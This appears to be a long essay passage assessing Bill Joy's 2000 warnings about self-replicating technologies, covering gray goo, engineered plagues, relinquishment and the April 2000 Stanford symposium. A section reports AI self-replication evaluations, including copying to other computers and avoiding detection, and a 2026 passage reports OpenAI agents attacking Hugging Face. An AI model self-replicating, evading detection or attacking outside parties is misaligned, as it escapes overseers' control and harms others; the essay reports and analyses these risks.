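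Biological weapons do not fit this contrast well. A contagious germ copies itself without new technology, and smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Later in the article, Joy wrote that biological weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to duplicate. If he was right about genetic engineering, the new danger was that creating them would become much easier.

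Joy also exaggerated the role of companies. Governments paid for most of the Human Genome Project, and in 2000 the Clinton administration announced a national nanotechnology programme. But this barely weakens his argument, because publicly funded scientists publish their results, and knowledge spreads at least as fast from journals as from companies.

### A plague, gray goo and a robot species

An engineered plague requires the least invention, because microbes already copy themselves and get everything they need from their victims. Joy had some sympathy with wider worries about genetically modified crops, but he said his main concern was that genetic engineering would give people the power to create a "White Plague", whether in a weapons programme, by accident or as an act of terrorism.

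Gray goo would first require somebody to build an assembler. Joy quoted a passage in which Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. The name reflects Drexler's point that replicators could wipe out all life and still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass; it does not describe their appearance. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to release them.

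Joy also pointed to chemistry as a sign that self-replication might be more common, and harder to control, than people thought. In 1996 the biologist Stuart Kauffman had discussed a protein fragment, 32 amino acids long, that helps to assemble copies of itself. But the fragment works by joining two shorter pieces that chemists have prepared and put in the solution, so it is no threat outside the flask.

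The third danger was a robot species. Once an intelligent robot existed, Joy wrote, it would be only a small step to one that could make "evolved copies of itself". Such copies might differ from the original and lose the restraints its builders had given it. But that step would be large, because a robot needs processors, motors and batteries, and a modern chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars and depends on suppliers around the world. No person, however intelligent, can make a processor alone. Knowledge would not be enough for robots to reproduce. They would also have to control a large part of an industrial economy, so the danger would be much the same as from Moravec's robot firms.

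Only one of the three dangers involves intelligent machines. Kurzweil's talk of robots had first made Joy worry, and Joy thought cheap computing power would speed up work in all three fields. But a plague or gray goo could kill everyone even if no machine ever became intelligent. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, a newspaper article written six months after Joy's, called the robotics concern "more far-out" than the others because machine intelligence had progressed so little. The difference also matters for the question asked at Stanford, because a plague would end the human species without putting another intelligent species in its place.

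### The odds of extinction

Joy cited two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil, who said people had always accused him of being an optimist, thought that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through".

Joy did not mention that Leslie's figure, from *The End of the World* (1996), covered the next five centuries. If the risk were the same every year, 30 percent over 500 years would be about 7 percent a century. Leslie reached the figure by judgement, not by calculating it from data, after surveying many dangers, from nuclear war and disease to new technologies.

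Joy wrote in a note to his article that the risk is substantially higher for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument, devised by the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the total will eventually be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Someone initially gives the smaller total a 5 percent chance. If they then treat their place in the order of births as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, that place is a thousand times more likely under the smaller total, and the 5 percent becomes 98 percent. Many philosophers reject the idea of a random draw. Leslie himself wrote that the argument only revises estimates that people have already made.

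Kurzweil's remark is even less precise, since it fits any risk below 50 percent, and he gave no time frame. He also expected people to merge with machines, so Joy might not have considered some of the survivors human.

Neither man was estimating the danger from self-replication alone, and the five steps are just as strong without these figures. Joy was right that both estimates leave out terrible outcomes short of extinction.

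### How fast gray goo could spread

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, published the first quantitative study of gray goo within weeks of Joy's article. He worked for Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers, so he had a reason to want a reassuring answer, but he gave his calculations in full.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, began by ignoring every practical obstacle. The smallest machine that he thought could digest living matter would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. After 109 doublings, the descendants of one machine would have used up all the carbon in living things. That would take about three hours. (Freitas assumed that each new part would start work before the rest of the machine was finished, and got just over two.)

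In practice, heat would slow the machines down, because building them would release a great deal of it:

1. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machinery gives off 100 million joules. For a mass equal to that of all life on Earth, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, the total is 5 × 10²³ joules.
2. Spread over 20 months, this is about 10¹⁶ watts, or between 5 and 6 percent of the power the Earth receives from the sun.
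3. The Earth's temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it has to radiate away, so the surface would warm by about 4°C.

Freitas judged that climate scientists would notice a warming of that size at once. Faster copying would produce more warming and be easier to detect. If the last round of copying took only twelve days, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water, and the machines could no longer use the living matter they needed. Machines that worked slowly enough to stay cool would take many years, and growing plants might replace much of what they consumed. He also thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be difficult to design.

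The reassurance depends on the machines giving off a lot of waste heat. Drexler had suggested that very refined chemistry might release only a thousandth as much, so the last round of replication could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas answered that nobody had a design that could do this.

One of Freitas's own cases also allows little warning. Replicators that floated in the air and lived on sunlight and atmospheric gases could block out the sun in about two days. If people noticed them when they had dimmed the sunlight by 1 percent, there would be about three and a half hours left before complete darkness. Freitas wrote that better dust monitors might detect them much earlier, but the monitors would first have to be developed. He still concluded that every scenario he had examined appeared to permit early detection.

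On an internet mailing list that May, Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate "too often about generalities", but had several concerns about the paper. Another member of the list, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that the first weapons to come from nanotechnology would probably be better jet fighters and large numbers of nuclear weapons, and that people would have to survive those first even if Freitas was right in every detail. This is a good reason not to take comfort from the paper, but it shifts the danger from self-replication back to war between states.

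### Whether anyone could build an assembler

Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that gray goo was impossible because assemblers themselves were impossible. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he first explained why anyone would want an assembler to copy itself. Even at a billion atoms a second, a single assembler would need about 19 million years to make a few grams of material.

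The chemist Richard Smalley raised two objections to molecular assemblers. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny arms to control them all, but arms made of atoms are too thick to fit into the space (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms being moved would also stick to the arms (the "sticky fingers" problem).

Drexler and several colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, replied that many reactions need only one moving part and one fixed part. They also pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins piece by piece in every living cell. They argued that ribosomes could not work if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems.

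Smalley accepted the example in 2003, but he wrote that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can make the materials of living things, not steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would hold molecules in position mechanically and would not need water. Smalley ended the exchange by telling Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children".

Neither Smalley nor Drexler settled the matter. The ribosome proves that molecular machines can build things, and Smalley was too quick to call the problems fundamental. But Drexler had no atom-by-atom design for an assembler, so chemists had nothing definite to test. If Smalley was right that such machines must work like living cells, the only dangerous replicators would be living ones, and the danger Joy saw in nanotechnology would become a form of the danger he saw in genetic engineering. By 2026, about six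 years after Joy's date for the breakthrough, nobody had built an assembler.

Drexler had meanwhile lost interest in machines that copy themselves. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that a factory of tiny machines, fixed in place and supplied with prepared chemicals, would be simpler and more efficient. According to University of Toronto Magazine, they also argued that natural chemicals vary too much for any replicator to feed on everything. Drexler said that year that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that talk of it had made rational public debate harder and drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition.

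Freitas and Merkle quoted a list from Phoenix's organisation of five abilities that gray goo would need to combine in one small package: moving about, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own blueprints and computer, breaking down whatever it found into usable chemicals, and building copies of itself from them. A factory machine can do only the last of these and stops working when unplugged. The organisation concluded that there was no risk at all of making gray goo by accident. That is probably too strong a claim about a technology that doesn't exist, but it is a good answer to Joy's fear of a simple laboratory accident.

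This does not address Joy's fear of deliberate misuse. The same organisation accepted that the laws of physics seem to allow gray goo and that somebody might combine the five abilities on purpose. It was particularly worried about irresponsible hobbyists, because so many people already wrote and released computer viruses for fun.

### What knowledge alone can do in biology

Biology gives Joy's argument its best support, since dangerous replicators already exist there. His claim that knowledge alone would enable a small group to use them is doubtful. In 2002 American scientists reported that they had made live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without using a sample of the virus. But they were experienced virologists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed.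 Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people.

The cult may have lacked practical skill, which people learn in the laboratory and rarely write down. Language models might make up for this by answering a beginner's questions as they arise. Hong and colleagues tested the idea in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks modelled on work with viruses. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models.

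The models made no clear difference to the main result. Of the people who had them, 5.2 percent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The group with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

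This counts against the claim that knowledge alone is enough, because everyone in the trial had access to a great deal of it and more than nine in ten still failed. But Joy was not worried about the average person. If one beginner in twenty can finish such a series of tasks within a summer, many people in a large population could, although making a weapon would be much harder than the trial's tasks. The result also applies only to models available in mid-2025. More capable ones have appeared since, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of them.

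### Copies on the network

Joy had worked on computer networking for 25 years and knew that messages could multiply out of control. He called this a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. He thought only the new technologies risked substantial damage in the physical world.

Joy's distinction between damage to computers and damage to the physical world did not last, because he had overlooked how much physical equipment people would connect to computers. In January 2003 a self-copying program called Slammer, which at first doubled every eight and a half seconds, reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. It put cash machines out of action and delayed flights. Stuxnet, which investigators identified in 2010, copied itself from computer to computer and damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In 2017 WannaCry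 led British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Still, engineers contained all these programs, and none came close to threatening human survival.

Such programs make exact copies or follow simple rules for varying them. An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be closer to Joy's robot species, without needing a body or a factory. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured some of the abilities this would take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models' success rate on simplified versions of the tasks rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025.

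The institute cautioned that models were still unlikely to manage this under real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row and avoid detection. A system with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. An earlier institute paper, *RepliBench* (2025), found that models could do many of the component tasks but had trouble setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Models are improving fast enough that these 2025 results are a poor guide to what later ones can do.

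AI systems also fit Joy's second step, but only once they are trained. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, the kind of large facility he thought the new dangers would not need. The trained model, though, is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied", and this is truer of a trained model than of anything he had in mind in 2000. But a copy does nothing until it runs, and the largest models run only on expensive specialised processors, which limit how far the copies can spread, much as the supply of living matter would limit gray goo. The processors' owners can also switch them off if they notice in time.

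## Giving up research or building defences

Joy wanted people to prevent runaway copying by never learning how to start it. He arrived at this proposal, relinquishment, by ruling out escape into space and protective shields.

Some people had suggested colonising the galaxy with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that travel from star to star and build copies of themselves on the way. Joy wrote that if Kurzweil and Moravec were right about the pace of progress, humanity might need to leave by the middle of the century. He asked who would take responsibility for the majority left behind, and he thought the dangers might well follow the people who left. He could have added that the probes are self-copying machines, so anyone able to build them could also build the kind of machines people were fleeing.

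Joy's case against shields matters more, because most of his critics hoped some form of defence would work. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the whole biosphere, made of tiny machines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy answered that it might develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. This objection is serious because such a shield would have to be almost everywhere and destroy things autonomously, which would make it nearly as frightening as gray goo. In late 2000, according to Freitas and Merkle, Joy called the idea "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

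### Agreement, inspection and an oath

Relinquishment first requires people to agree on what to give up. Joy named three fields but no particular experiments, and the attendee who wrote for Slashdot left the Stanford meeting unsure what form the restraint would take. Joy later told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that including solutions would have made his article less striking. Without more detail, his proposal was hard to judge. A ban on all nanotechnology would have stopped much harmless chemistry, and nobody could yet build the free-living assemblers that a narrower ban would have covered.

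Governments would then have to check that people were keeping the agreement. Joy thought this had been simpler with nuclear weapons, because civilian and military work were reasonably separate, test explosions were easy to detect, and instruments could measure radioactivity. Civilian and military work are harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A laboratory that grows a virus to make a vaccine looks much like one that grows it to make a weapon. Joy wrote that verification becomes harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Inspectors would have to visit companies as well as government laboratories, and examine what people did on computers as well as in the laboratory. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and trade secrets, and suggested new legal protection for intellectual property to make the inspections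 acceptable.

A simple calculation shows why inspectors would have to tell the two kinds of work apart very reliably. Suppose that ten of 10,000 laboratories are breaking the rules, and that inspectors catch nine of them but also mistake 1 percent of the honest laboratories for offenders. They would then accuse about 100 innocent laboratories and miss one offender. That would be a respectable result for most treaties, but it would not be enough for a technology with which one laboratory could kill everybody.

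Joy wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. He cited Hans Bethe, a senior physicist from the wartime atomic bomb project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Scientists who saw a breach would need the courage to report it, "even at high personal cost". Joy didn't propose any legal protection for them, which is a weakness in his plan, because an oath can't stop a government from jailing whistleblowers. Russian authorities jailed the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in 1992 after he disclosed a secret nerve agent programme.

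Joy's account of the atomic bomb suggests that it would be hard for an oath to stop a project already under way. The physicists started work because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience. Joy thought the project continued largely because the first test was so near.

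### Biological weapons as a precedent

The first attempt at relinquishment that Joy described failed. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that countries hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency, but the UN never adopted the plan. His much more successful example was biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in November 1969 without waiting for other countries. Joy explained that the United States would be safer if it never developed such weapons, because others could easily copy them once they existed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans their development, production and stockpiling, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for poison gas.

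Joy called this a "shining example", but he didn't mention that the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 convention. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a maker of medicines and vaccines. According to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its height, working on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, eight years before Joy's article.

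The 1972 convention had no inspectors. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in 1991. Joy was therefore right that relinquishment needs verification, but wrong to suggest that the convention had already provided much of it. Diplomats were negotiating an inspection system when Joy wrote. The talks met the kind of resistance he had predicted and collapsed in 2001, when the American government rejected the draft on the grounds that it would expose trade secrets and defensive research without catching cheats.

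The Soviet case doesn't show that Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was a mistake, because the Soviet Union never used them in a war and the United States still had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But that deterrent makes the decision a poor guide to giving up profitable technologies, since a company that abandons its best product has nothing comparable in reserve. Nixon also kept defensive research, so American scientists went on studying dangerous germs and publishing their results. Joy was asking scientists to forgo some of that knowledge, which the convention had never required.

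The chemical convention, which came into force in 1997, is a better model for what Joy wanted. Its inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military ones, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that member countries had declared. Members have still violated it. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators found that its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for than engineered germs would be, because an army needs tonnes of nerve gas, but an outbreak of a contagious virus can start from a single vial.

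### Whether defences could keep up

Moravec spoke after Joy at Stanford and compared the new dangers to dynamite. Knowledge of how to make it had spread from person to person, he said, and anyone could build a fertiliser bomb, yet societies had survived because they developed ways to deal with bombers. He gave evolution as a parallel. The first self-reproducing organisms presumably had no immune systems and just grew, until some of their descendants began consuming other organisms, which were the best raw materials. Immune systems evolved in response.

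He expected people to respond to an engineered disease in the same way. The disease would most probably come from a well-funded military laboratory, and it might do considerable damage. But then the world would mobilise, and perhaps a thousand times as many people would work on a cure as had worked on the disease. He said that nanotechnology could also cancel out biotechnology, and that people could evade diseases altogether by becoming machines.

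Dynamite is a weak comparison because an explosion doesn't spread. The recipe can be copied, but each bomber has to make a new bomb. The comparison with immune systems is closer, but they evolved through the deaths of vast numbers of unprotected organisms. Moravec said openly that people would do some of the sorting by trial and error, which works only for dangers that leave enough survivors to try again.

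His thousandfold advantage also depends on time. If an infection doubles every three days and nothing slows it, one case becomes a billion in about 90 days. During the covid-19 pandemic, Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and in December Britain became the first country to authorise a vaccine that had completed a large trial. This was extraordinarily quick, but the disease had already killed about 1.5 million people by official counts. More scientists would not have shortened the trials much, because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. Kurzweil himself pointed out, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, that a bioterrorist doesn't need a drug regulator to approve his innovations.

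In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy told Walker he thought attackers had the advantage because a defence has to be perfect. Someone defending against viruses has to stop every one, including those nobody has seen before. A defence that stops 99 percent of attacks has only about a 37 percent chance of stopping 100 in a row.

A defence against something contagious can work without being perfect. An outbreak dies away once each case causes, on average, less than one new case. If each infected person would otherwise infect four others, protecting a little over three-quarters of the population is enough. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, largely by finding cases and vaccinating the people around them. Self-replication, the property that worried Joy, therefore gives defenders a chance they wouldn't have against a bomb, because they can interrupt the copying after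 an attack has begun. To do that, they still need a vaccine or some other method in time.

Merkle thought more research was needed to settle the argument. At Stanford he said that people first had to find out whether nanotechnology favoured attack or defence, and that giving up research would prevent this. When Joy later asked him which side biological weapons favoured, Merkle said he wasn't sure.

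The attendee who wrote the Slashdot summary found this embarrassing for Merkle, but several readers disagreed. One of them argued that the answer was unclear, since nature contains neither a perfect immune system nor a microbe that always wins. Another, who had been in the hall, reported that Joy asked for a show of hands on whether nanotechnology favoured attack or defence. About half the audience chose attack and about a third chose defence. When Merkle asked who thought more study was needed, over two-thirds raised their hands.

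Joy's question was better than it appears from the argument over embarrassment. Governments had studied biological weapons for decades, yet an expert on replicating machines still could not tell whether those weapons favoured attackers or defenders. Nanotechnology research might prove just as inconclusive, and would meanwhile produce designs that an attacker could use. But some of the research Merkle wanted was quite safe. Freitas's study of gray goo needed only physics and arithmetic, and it showed that waste heat could give defenders a warning.

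Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, looked for evidence in computer viruses, the one kind of artificial replicator people had already lived with. He recalled early fears that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers had responded with antivirus software, and he put the remaining damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefits of computers and networks. He acknowledged the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, but thought it strengthened his case. Because the viruses are rarely deadly, he argued, more people are willing to release them and others are fairly relaxed about stopping them. He expected a far more intense response to a lethal replicator.

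His estimate of the damage has held up fairly well. Joy told Reiss in 2003 that the world had been lucky nobody had released a virus that erased people's disks. NotPetya did something very similar in 2017, and the White House put the damage at around $10 billion, about an eightieth of 1 percent of the world's output that year. But defenders of computers can recover from a first attack. Companies hit by NotPetya reinstalled their systems from backups, and antivirus firms often learn to recognise a new program from the first computers it infects. A first attack on people may already be a catastrophe, and average losses from earlier years don't measure the danger of an attack that ends humanity.

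### Whether a ban could hold

Moravec put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero". He agreed with Joy that they needed no special materials and could be developed on a small scale, but drew the opposite conclusion. Companies also had a tremendous incentive to continue. A firm that slightly improves one process grows at the expense of its rivals, which must follow or disappear. American manufacturers had the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" in the late 1980s, when Japanese industry was doing well.

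Kurzweil agreed that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for companies and nations. He argued that if governments banned a broad field, responsible scientists would leave it and the work would continue underground, without ethics or regulation. Terrorists would then have a monopoly on the expertise. Merkle made this objection more sharply in an interview with *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that relinquishment "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". He argued that a ban that is 99.99 percent effective merely ensures that the remaining 0.01 percent will develop the technology.

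Merkle's argument against a ban works only if a group that ignores it can develop assemblers alone, and Joy wanted to deny such a group the knowledge to do so. If a ban left only one of 10,000 groups working, and effort simply added up, that group would need 10,000 years to do what all of them could have done in one. Research doesn't add up so neatly, but a group without colleagues, suppliers or published results will be much slower. The Soviet programme supports Merkle better, because it shows that a government with tens of thousands of staff may ignore a ban. Even so, a ban that delayed a dangerous technology by twenty years would be worth something, particularly if other people used the time to prepare defences.

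Freitas and Merkle quote a historical example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. He wrote that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that as a result German missiles fell on London and not the other way round. The law did hinder British rocket enthusiasts between the wars. But the German army built its missiles through a huge state programme, and the British government was free to do the same but chose to spend its money on other weapons.

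John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, disputed the assumption that technology keeps advancing unless somebody forbids it. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) wrote that Joy had tunnel vision, seeing the technology clearly but not the governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements that shape it. In the 1950s, futurists had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists predicted apocalypse. Neither prediction came true, because protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and arms treaties slowed the industry drastically.

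John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid gave genetically modified food as a more recent example of society checking a technology. It had seemed unstoppable a year earlier, but then consumers boycotted it and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid also accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if all the steps after the first few were trivial. Several of Joy's steps, such as the one from self-copying protein fragments to a robot species, were enormous.

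If Brown and Duguid were right, Moravec was wrong that nothing could stop a profitable technology. Their evidence therefore supports relinquishment more than they seem to have intended. It is less reassuring about weapons. While public opposition was slowing nuclear power, the world's nuclear arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five in 1964 to nine. Much of the opposition to reactors also followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, whereas Joy worried that a first accident with a self-copying technology might leave nobody able to learn from it. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of modified crops in 2000 and about 190 million in 2019, so the boycotts mostly affected where people grew them.

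Brown and Duguid criticised Joy's predictions about robots, writing that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability or linguistic competence of a five-year-old. Language models have since made that judgement out of date. Their point about warnings has lasted better. They argued that Malthus, who predicted famine, and H. G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush society, both helped to prevent what they foresaw by alarming people into action. Malthus is a doubtful example, since better farming was the main reason the famine he predicted did not happen. But the general point is sound, and it means Joy's article was useful even if his remedy was wrong.

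### Safer machines in place of a ban

Merkle had a technical proposal for preventing gray goo, called the broadcast architecture. Drexler's original assembler carried a complete set of plans for itself, as a bacterium does. Freitas and Merkle describe how to separate the plans from the machine:

1. A large central computer, under human control, stores the plans and works out each step.
2. It broadcasts simple instructions to a great many tiny constructors, for example as pulses of pressure in the surrounding fluid.
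3. Each constructor carries out the instruction it has just received and stores no plan of its own.
4. If the broadcast stops, or a constructor drifts out of range, it can no longer build anything.

Living cells work partly in this way. The nucleus holds the DNA and sends out instructions, which as many as ten million ribosomes follow to make proteins. The arrangement also makes the constructors smaller and simpler and lets the operator quickly switch them to a new product, so manufacturers would have a commercial reason to adopt it even if they didn't care about safety.

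Making machines depend on broadcast instructions would not restrain somebody who wanted to do harm, because a hostile builder could put the plans back into the machines. Freitas and Merkle conceded that a safe version doesn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. A member of the Stanford audience pointed out that machines that obey broadcasts can also have security flaws, which could let an intruder send them bad instructions.

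The safeguard is still worth having against accidents, because an honest company would have no reason to remove it. Joy worried about accidents a great deal. He told Walker that he was less concerned about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome nobody had foreseen.

*Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version of the Foresight Institute's rules for nanotechnology on 14 June, but a workshop in Monterey had drafted them in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's article. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making the machines depend on broadcast instructions or on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. They could also program the machines to stop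 working on a set date.

Another rule was meant to prevent evolution. Each machine that carried its own blueprint had to keep it encrypted. With a suitable cipher, a single copying error would turn the whole plan into nonsense, and the altered machine could build nothing. Living things can evolve because they usually still work after a small mutation, which natural selection can then favour. The rule is an elegant answer to Joy's fear that robots would make evolved copies of themselves, but it would not stop a machine designed to be dangerous from the start.

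The rules were voluntary. The Foresight Institute pointed to the American guidelines on genetic engineering from the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories had followed although they didn't have to. It proposed to keep the most advanced tools from developers who refused to comply, and hoped that later versions of the rules would be precise enough to become law. The participants did not endorse a treaty, because they feared that only law-abiding countries would keep it. Nobody has been able to find out how well the rules would work, because there have been no assemblers to regulate.

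Joy took part in revising them. In May 2000 he suggested that developers should have to buy insurance, so that the riskiest projects would become the most expensive. He still held this view in *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), where he said that companies should "price catastrophe into the cost of doing business". Insurance works well for damage that an insurer can pay for, but badly for the disasters Joy feared most, because a company can't lose more than it owns and no insurer could compensate the dead. Joy knew of this objection, since a note to his *Wired* article cites a paper by David Forrest, which concluded that no developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere.

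Kurzweil adopted the Foresight rules as his example of "fine-grained" relinquishment. He rejected giving up all technology, which Kaczynski wanted, and giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology. He was willing to give up particular designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild or that carry their own plans for doing so. He combined this with regulation, research on defences, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. By his account, he and Joy disagreed only about how narrowly to define what should be given up.

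Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski again to show that nobody could give up a whole field. Kaczynski had written that medical progress depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computing, so people can't get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep only the good ones. Kurzweil agreed that benefits and risks were deeply entangled, but fine-grained relinquishment can work only if they are separable for particular designs, even if not for whole fields. That may well be true of assemblers, given the factory designs that Drexler later preferred, but it is harder to believe of biology. Kurzweil acknowledged that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology and that college laboratories might soon be able to make dangerous germs, so his best example of fine-grained relinquishment didn't apply to the nearest danger.

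Joy and Kurzweil came to agree on one biological case. In October 2005, after scientists had published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, they wrote together in the *New York Times* that publishing it was extremely foolish. They asked for international agreements to limit such publications and a large programme to develop defences against new viruses. Joy had moved some way from his article. He told Huang that his venture capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, to pay for antivirals, rapid tests and vaccines that manufacturers could produce quickly. Freitas and Merkle quote him as having "finally admitted" in 2003 that people should give "the good guys a head start". But in the same interview with Reiss he said he stood by everything he had written, and he continued to argue for withholding dangerous information. He seems to have accepted defences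 as an addition to relinquishment, at least for natural and engineered diseases, where the defences didn't threaten to become a new danger themselves.

### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies had already paused some of their work. OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. Later in September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our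 alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. President Trump refused to slow development, saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with six companies on 29 September is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Joy had asked for much more than these pauses, wanting everybody to give up certain knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with inspections of every company. OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some work, intending to resume it with better safeguards, and neither gave up a line of research. Amodei's evaluators are the closest thing to Joy's inspectors, but they would oversee continuing work rather than check that it had stopped.

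## The Stanford symposium of April 2000

Joy defended his article at Stanford on Saturday 1 April 2000, while it was still on the newsstands. He shared the stage with Kurzweil, Moravec and an editor of the magazine that had published it. The meeting ran from 1:00 to 5:30 p.m. in a lecture hall on the university's science and engineering quadrangle, and was free and open to anyone. The announcement that Engelbart passed on lists seven sponsors. Most were academic, including the Symbolic Systems Program and the departments of computer science and philosophy. The others included a television channel and the business school's Futurist Club.

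The programme changed while Hofstadter was planning it. A mailing-list notice from mid-March called the event a "Kurzweil/Moravec Symposium". *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, Callison-Burch's advance notice on Slashdot, also named Joy as a speaker. The final announcement added Holland as a fourth primary speaker and gave Merkle, Kelly, Drake and Koza as panel members. It still mentioned "three main speakers and five additional panelists", so Holland was probably promoted late. The audience was to join in for the last third of the programme, about an hour and a half.

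Far more people came than the hall could seat. The Ceptual Institute's reporter put the crowd at 700 to 800. The attendee who wrote for Slashdot described a second full room where people watched on live video. The audience enjoyed the irony when microphones failed and the lights dimmed without warning.

### Recordings and recollections

Hofstadter meant to sell a video of the event. Spike Jones, who was standing near him beforehand, overheard him say he was uncomfortable with all the private cameras and pocket recorders in the room. The magazine *Dr. Dobb's* gradually released the official recordings on its webcast site, TechNetCast. *Stanford Spiritual Robots Webcast* (Steven, 2000) reported that only Hofstadter's introduction was available at the end of May. Three weeks later, *spiritual robots replace us?* (Tripathi, 2000) listed five more talks, with the rest due by the end of June. The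 Foresight Institute's notice, *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, called the event the best debate on machine intelligence in academia for years. The institute was not neutral, since it had described Merkle as one of its own.

Transcripts of Kelly's and Moravec's talks survive, but for the panel discussion the best evidence is often what attendees wrote in the following days, and they disagree even about the order of speakers. Everyone puts Kurzweil first and Joy second. The Ceptual Institute's reporter then puts Holland before Moravec, while Craig Kaplan's notes, which the institute also published, reverse the two. The webcast listing gives Kaplan's order and is probably right, because the webcast's editors had the tapes. The transcript in Kelly (2000), in *Spiritual Robots*, is numbered Part 6, which fits either order if the introduction was Part 1. Kelly also told the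 audience that Drake would speak about extraterrestrials, so Drake must have followed him.

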